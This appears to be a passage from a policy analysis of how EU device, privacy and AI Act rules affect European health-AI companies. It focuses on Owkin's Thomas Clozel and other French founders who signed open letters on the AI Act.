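Device law is a more plausible obstacle for a company that makes cancer tests. Under the old EU directive, notified bodies checked only about 8% of in vitro tests. The Commission estimated in 2021 that the IVDR would raise the share to about 80%. Before the new rules, Europe was, if anything, the easier market to enter. In a 2021 paper in *The Lancet Digital Health*, Urs Muehlematter, Paola Daniore and Kerstin Vokinger counted 222 AI-based medical devices approved in the United States and 240 in Europe between 2015 and early 2020. Of the 124 sold in both places, 80 reached the European market first. The totals are approximate because Europe had no public register, so the researchers compiled the European list from company information and other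 sources. The study cannot show what effect the MDR and IVDR have had since, but it shows that a lack of approvals was not holding European companies back in those years.

There is direct evidence that the GDPR raised companies' costs. In *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production*, Mert Demirer and colleagues (2024) used seven years of records from a large cloud-computing provider to compare European companies with similar American ones before and after the law took effect in 2018. Relative to the American companies, the European ones cut their data storage by 26% and their data processing by 15%. The researchers estimated that the GDPR had raised the cost of data by about 20% on average. Mario Draghi, the former president of the European Central Bank, has used this figure to argue for a radical simplification of the law. But the study does not measure how patients benefited, and it covers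 companies of all kinds. Hospitals had duties of medical confidentiality long before the GDPR, so the extra cost in health could be larger or smaller.

The gap in capital is far larger than 20%. According to Draghi's 2024 report on European competitiveness, venture investment in AI in 2023 was about $8 billion in the EU, $68 billion in the United States and $15 billion in China. But capital and regulation overlap as explanations. Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman found in *Marketing Science* (2021) that after the GDPR took effect, young technology companies in Europe raised less money relative to those elsewhere. They measured only the short run, and no plausible effect of this kind would explain the eightfold gap between the EU and the United States.

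Europe is most fragmented over payment. An approved test can be sold throughout the EU, but each member state decides what its health system will pay for, so a company wins approval once and then has to argue for payment up to 27 times. America has a large advantage in its national system of billing codes, but the codes have not solved the problem. Kevin Wu and colleagues searched 11 billion American insurance claims from 2018 to mid-2023 for codes created specifically for medical AI. They reported in *NEJM AI* that only two uses, in heart disease and diabetic eye disease, had passed 10,000 claims. Clozel's complaint about payers therefore applied to America too, and by itself does little to explain why Europe would fall behind.

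Access to data is another problem. In an essay for the OECD, Owkin's Mathieu Galtier gives the example of a heart-attack model trained only on patients from one young, mostly white London suburb, which would be of little use for the rest of Britain. Galtier explains that most patient data are scattered across hospitals and research centres. This is partly because of the law, but also because records are incompatible and institutions have no reason to cooperate. *Secondary use under the European Health Data Space* (2025), from the Dutch institute TNO, describes the EHDS as an attempt to fix this fragmentation, so on data access European companies are waiting for a regulation to help them.

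Risto Uuk, who works on EU policy at the Future of Life Institute, and the Estonian investor Sten Tamkivi argued in 2025 that other red tape matters more than AI safeguards. Their argument holds fairly well for health AI, because device law, privacy law and 27 payment systems already affect a company's sales, while the AI Act's device duties are still two years away. It will be weaker after 2028, when manufacturers must also meet those duties. Uuk's employer campaigns for AI safeguards, so he also has a stake in the conclusion.

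American and Chinese competitors also face rules. Drug and device regulators in both countries review medical AI, and China restricts foreign access to its citizens' genetic data. Europe's rules may still be more burdensome overall.

Clozel's own remarks fit the explanations about data and payment best. In 2020 he described the GDPR as a hurdle that Owkin had found a way around, and his plainest complaint was about the insurers. Capital does not seem to have been much of a problem for him. He recalled Google's venture arm as an understanding investor, and in *Owkin*, a Pulse 2.0 interview after the Waiv spin-out, he said the company had raised more than $300 million. When the interviewer asked about challenges, he chose a scientific one, getting AI to explain and generalise where it now only predicts. The two letters are the only evidence that he thinks AI regulation is seriously holding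 Europe back.

### Owkin's interest in access to data

Clozel has a commercial reason to care about data. When Pulse 2.0 asked him what sets Owkin apart, he put "real patient data at scale" first and described a network of scientists and partners that includes more than 800 hospitals. Owkin keeps adding sources of data. In March 2026 the Scottish health board NHS Lothian agreed to provide pathology images, according to Owkin (2026). The company also earns money from data directly. In September 2026 Owkin (2026) announced that it would license K Pro, together with several kinds of patient data, to the French drug company Servier.

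Owkin could also benefit from some strict rules, because limits on moving records make a company that can work without moving them more valuable. The Atlantic Council, an American think tank, expects EU rules to push health data towards a federated model over the next few years and to create friction with American companies used to pooling it. That would suit Owkin. The company already reassures patients in its *Patient information* that French data protection rules are "among the strictest" in the EU. It also advertises that its hospital partners keep control of GDPR compliance in federated projects, which leaves them with much of the compliance work.

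Clozel may be right to praise Europe's data and the practice of keeping records inside hospitals, but Owkin also benefits from both. This commercial interest matters most for the European Health Data Space (EHDS). Once competitors can apply for the same data, Owkin could lose some of the advantage it has built hospital by hospital, unless projects like the one in Estonia give it a head start.

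## How Clozel's position compares with that of other French founders

Clozel is one of at least six French founders who signed both open letters. Two of the others are Arthur Mensch, who runs the AI developer Mistral AI, and Jean-Charles Samuelian-Werve, who runs the health insurer Alan. Several founders in French health technology signed only the first letter, including four in this table:

| Founder | Company | June 2023 | July 2025 |
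|---|---|---|---|
| Thomas Clozel | Owkin (drug research, formerly also diagnostics) | Yes | Yes |
| Arthur Mensch | Mistral AI (general-purpose models) | Yes | Yes |
| Jean-Charles Samuelian-Werve | Alan (health insurance) | Yes | Yes |
| Alexandre Lebrun | Nabla (an AI assistant that writes up consultations) | Yes | No |
| Franck Le Ouay | Lifen (exchange of medical documents) | Yes | No |
| Céline Lazorthes | Resilience (remote monitoring of cancer patients) | Yes | No |
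| Yann Fleureau | Cardiologs (software that reads electrocardiograms) | Yes | No |

The first letter was mainly about what the law should regulate, and the second about when it should apply. The signatures therefore roughly indicate the founders' positions on both questions, though it is easy to read too much into them.

### Why a missing signature proves little

Lebrun and the other three did not necessarily change their minds about the AI Act. Only about 20 of the people who signed the *Open letter to the representatives of the European Commission* in 2023 signed again in 2025, and nobody has suggested that all the others now support the Act.

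The 2025 letter came from one coalition, so a founder outside it may never have seen the text. The list published by the EU AI Champions Initiative shows only one signatory per organisation. All three Mistral founders signed in 2023, but only Mensch signed in 2025. Alan had two signatories in 2023 and one in 2025.

Fleureau signed the 2023 letter as co-founder of Cardiologs, which the Dutch company Philips had agreed to buy in 2021. He did not sign the 2025 letter asking for the delay, but the chief executive of Philips, Roy Jakobs, did.

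The signatures that do appear are not all independent either. *Mistral's secret powerbroker keeps Europe's AI hopes alive* (Berthelot and Bergen, 2025) describes Samuelian-Werve as a co-founding adviser and board member of Mistral. Cédric O, who helped organise the 2023 letter, was another early adviser to the company.

### Models or uses

Mensch has made the fullest case for regulating how people use AI rather than the underlying models. In October 2023 he told a conference that a model is a tool, "almost as a programming language", and that whoever builds an application with it is responsible for its safety. Mistral had just released its first model without any moderation, and users could get detailed bomb-making instructions from it, according to Sifted's *It is up to developers — not builders — to make AI safe* (2023). Mensch said this was not a mistake. He thought the safest approach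 was to build a model that can answer anything and then tell it what not to answer, using tools that companies like Mistral should provide.

He put the argument more sharply in a statement on 16 November 2023, quoted by Willison (2023): "We cannot regulate an engine devoid of usage." He argued that governments ban malware but do not regulate the C programming language just because someone might write malware in it. *Europe's quest to lead in AI regulation is in serious doubt* (Meyer, 2023) reported that Germany, France and Italy unexpectedly rejected the push to regulate foundation models in the Act that same month.

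Mensch's position in November went further than the letter he and Clozel had signed in June. The signatories had called for developers to test new models for safety before release and to have a duty of care in developing them. Mensch now said that nothing in the models' behaviour justified changing the regulatory framework. Clozel's signature on the June letter therefore does not commit him to Mensch's view.

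Mensch is right that a regulator cannot say how accurate a model must be without knowing its use. An error rate tolerable in software for drafting emails could be unacceptable in a cancer test. He also has an answer to the worry that model developers would escape all pressure. According to TubeGraph's machine-made summary of a podcast interview, he argued for "second order pressure", in which regulators press the makers of applications, who then demand models that are easier to control and verify.

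The comparison with a programming language is weaker for dangerous capabilities. Someone who wants to write malware in C still has to know how, whereas Mistral's first model supplied instructions for making a bomb. The Future of Life Institute's *Protect the EU AI Act* (2023) also disputes the claim that a model is not a product, noting that companies such as OpenAI charge for access to theirs. A flaw in a widely used model also spreads to every application built on it. The International Bar Association's *The regulation of foundation models in the EU AI Act* compares models to wholesale components in telecoms, where regulators oversee wholesale access as well as the services that consumers buy.

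Mensch's objection to how the Act singles out the largest models is better founded. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk" if its training took more than $10^{25}$ computing operations. A common estimate of training compute is $C \approx 6ND$, where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ is the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens would take about $9 \times 10^{24}$ operations, just under the threshold. With 17 trillion tokens it would be just over, although its uses might be the same. In the podcast, Mensch called rules of this kind an "ill-directed burden". The threshold can be defended on the grounds that developers can calculate compute before anyone uses the model, and that they may contest the presumption.

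### What a law on uses alone would mean for a cancer test

If the EU had adopted Mensch's approach and dropped every duty on general-purpose models, Mistral would not have to document its models for regulators, publish a summary of the training data or, for its largest models, test for systemic risks. The company that sells MSIntuit CRC would gain nothing, because all of the test's AI Act duties come from its medical use. The test would still have to comply with both the AI Act and device law, which Chambers' *Healthcare AI 2025* (2025) calls "dual conformity".

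A diagnostics company that built a test on someone else's model could even be worse off. The supplier would hold much of the information about the model that belongs in the test's technical file. Today the developer of a general-purpose model must give some of this information to companies that build on the model, unless the model is open-source and below the systemic-risk threshold. Without that duty, the diagnostics company would depend more on what it could negotiate, although Article 25 of the Act also requires suppliers to a high-risk system to agree in writing on the information they will provide. But Mensch's second-order pressure works best for customers who can switch suppliers, and a small company with one approved test cannot easily replace the model in that test.

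The Centre for Future Generations' *Europe's imperative to shape a safe AI future* made a related criticism of the Franco-German-Italian proposal in 2023. It argued that regulation would mainly affect everyday uses and smaller businesses, while a few large technology companies regulated themselves.

Changes at both companies complicate this comparison. Mistral now builds business applications for customers as well as models, so a law regulating uses of AI would cover more of its work than it would have in 2023. Owkin has spun out its diagnostics, and a law that exempted models would benefit it only if it released a general-purpose one.

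This conflict of interests follows from the structure of the law. Clozel and Mensch are not known to have argued over it, and they signed the same two letters.

Another of Mistral's proposals would help medical AI more. In its white paper "European AI: a playbook to own it", Mistral AI wants the EU to exempt companies from a requirement if they already meet an equivalent one under another regulation. Where the AI Act overlaps with device law, this would probably save a diagnostics company more work than it would save Mistral. The new Article 2(13) is similar but requires the Commission to act first.

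### When the rules should apply

Mensch's public statements about timing are less consistent than his argument about models. According to Bertuzzi (2025), he said in March 2025 that the AI Act had been premature and too focused on technology, but that regulation was "in a workable state" and was not Europe's biggest problem. Four months later he signed the request for a two-year clock-stop.

Mistral then accepted the rules that Mensch had asked the Commission to delay. MLex's *Google signs EU's code of practice for AI models* (2025) reports that Mistral had signed the Commission's code of practice for general-purpose models by 30 July 2025, three days before the duties began to apply. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists Mistral and Black Forest Labs, a German developer whose co-founder had also signed the letter, as signatories. Elon Musk's xAI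 signed only the chapter on safety and security, but the Commission lists no such limit for Mistral.

Signing the code did not really contradict the signatories' complaints, one of which was that the code had not come out. Once it had, signing was the easiest way for a developer to show compliance. Mistral's decision to sign suggests that the company, at least, could manage the duties without two more years, though it does not show that Mensch had come to like the law.

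*Can Europe have its AI moment?* (Praas, Balland and Ríos, 2026) reported that Mensch presented the playbook in Brussels on 7 April 2026. Mistral now wanted standards and guidelines to be available before any new rules apply, rather than a fixed delay. Like the DIGITAL SME Alliance's request, this would tie the delay to its cause. But it would leave the high-risk duties for diagnostics without a definite start date, and companies that sit on the standards committees would have less reason to hurry.

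Lebrun's objection in 2023 was also about timing. He appeared on the 20VC podcast on 18 June, twelve days before the organisers published the first letter. The full title of the episode, 20VC's *Why No Models Today Will Be Used in a Year* (2023), includes the words "Why EU AI Regulation is a Disaster". Deciphr's *Why No Models Today Will Be Used in a Year*, a machine-made summary of the episode, gets his name wrong, so its wording may not be exact. According to this summary, Lebrun said that every language model trained in the previous three years would be illegal in Europe, and that start-ups like his might have to move. He wanted legislators to wait until the real risks were clearer and to involve people who work in the field.

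The prediction was too gloomy, at least for the final law. Developers whose models were already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, and Nabla's *Bringing clinicians back to patients* still lists Paris and New York as the company's two hubs. But someone who thought in 2023 that it was too early to regulate could easily have supported a delay in 2025, which is another reason not to infer much from the absence of Lebrun's signature.

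Clozel has given no reasons of his own for wanting the clock-stop, so it is unclear whether he would have accepted something like Mistral's rule on standards. Samuelian-Werve may have had a more immediate interest in the date. Annex III of the Act lists AI that assesses risk or sets prices for individuals in health insurance. If Alan uses such systems, the August 2026 date in the letter clearly applied to them. It is less certain that the date applied to Owkin's tests.

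### How openly the founders have argued their case

Mensch has argued about the AI Act in public for three years, most recently under oath before a committee of inquiry of the French National Assembly on 12 May 2026. According to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 42* (2026), he called the lack of a single market the main burden on European companies. He said he had signed hundreds of documents to open offices in about ten countries, each with its own labour law, taxes and rules on employee shares. He then complained of a pile of more or less coherent data laws (the GDPR, copyright law and the AI Act), enforced by a different authority in each country.

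Mistral employs five people, 0.5% of its 1,000 staff, to deal with compliance, and Mensch called the cost bearable for a company of its size. He was more worried that new founders would be scared off and leave for the United States. He said France was losing many entrepreneurs this way, though he gave no figures. He also rejected the idea that regulation protects European companies from American ones, arguing that large companies can absorb the cost and have more lobbyists in Brussels. "Regulation favours the big players," he told the committee, in the translation in Paperjam's *Luxembourg held up as an example by Arthur Mensch*.

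Mensch supports at least one new obligation. According to ITPro's *Mistral CEO calls for AI cultural levy*, he has proposed that major AI companies pay a levy on content in Europe to fund the cultural sector.

Lebrun was just as blunt in 2023, but no later statement of his on the Act is known. He has since become chief executive of AMI Labs, which raised $1.03 billion to develop a new kind of AI model, according to HLTH's *AMI and Nabla Advance ‘World Models’ to Power Agentic Healthcare AI* (2026). He founded the company with the AI researcher Yann LeCun, another signatory of the 2023 letter. Lebrun remains chairman of Nabla, so he now has a stake in both models and their medical uses. When Nabla announced its partnership with AMI Labs, it referred to "FDA-certifiable" systems, meaning ones that the American regulator could approve. This may reflect the size of the American market more than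 any dislike of European rules.

Samuelian-Werve is closest to Clozel in this respect, since he is also not known to have argued against the Act in his own words.

Not every French founder in the field is critical. David Gruson, who founded Ethik-IA to promote human oversight of AI in health care, thought the Act struck the right balance between technological progress and basic rights, provided that the national authorities applied it in that spirit, according to Le Quotidien du Médecin's *L'IA est une lame de fond*. He also expected that legislators would have to revise it as the technology advanced. Gruson has a stake in the human oversight that the Act requires, and he does not have to pay for a device maker's compliance.

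Louis Létinier, co-founder of the medical software company Synapse Medicine, wants Europe to have health AI companies large enough to compete with American ones. He told BNP Paribas, whose investment arm owns a stake in Synapse, that this would require regulatory harmonisation. He was not speaking specifically about the AI Act, but a founder who wants one set of rules instead of 27 could see some advantage in an EU regulation, even a demanding one.
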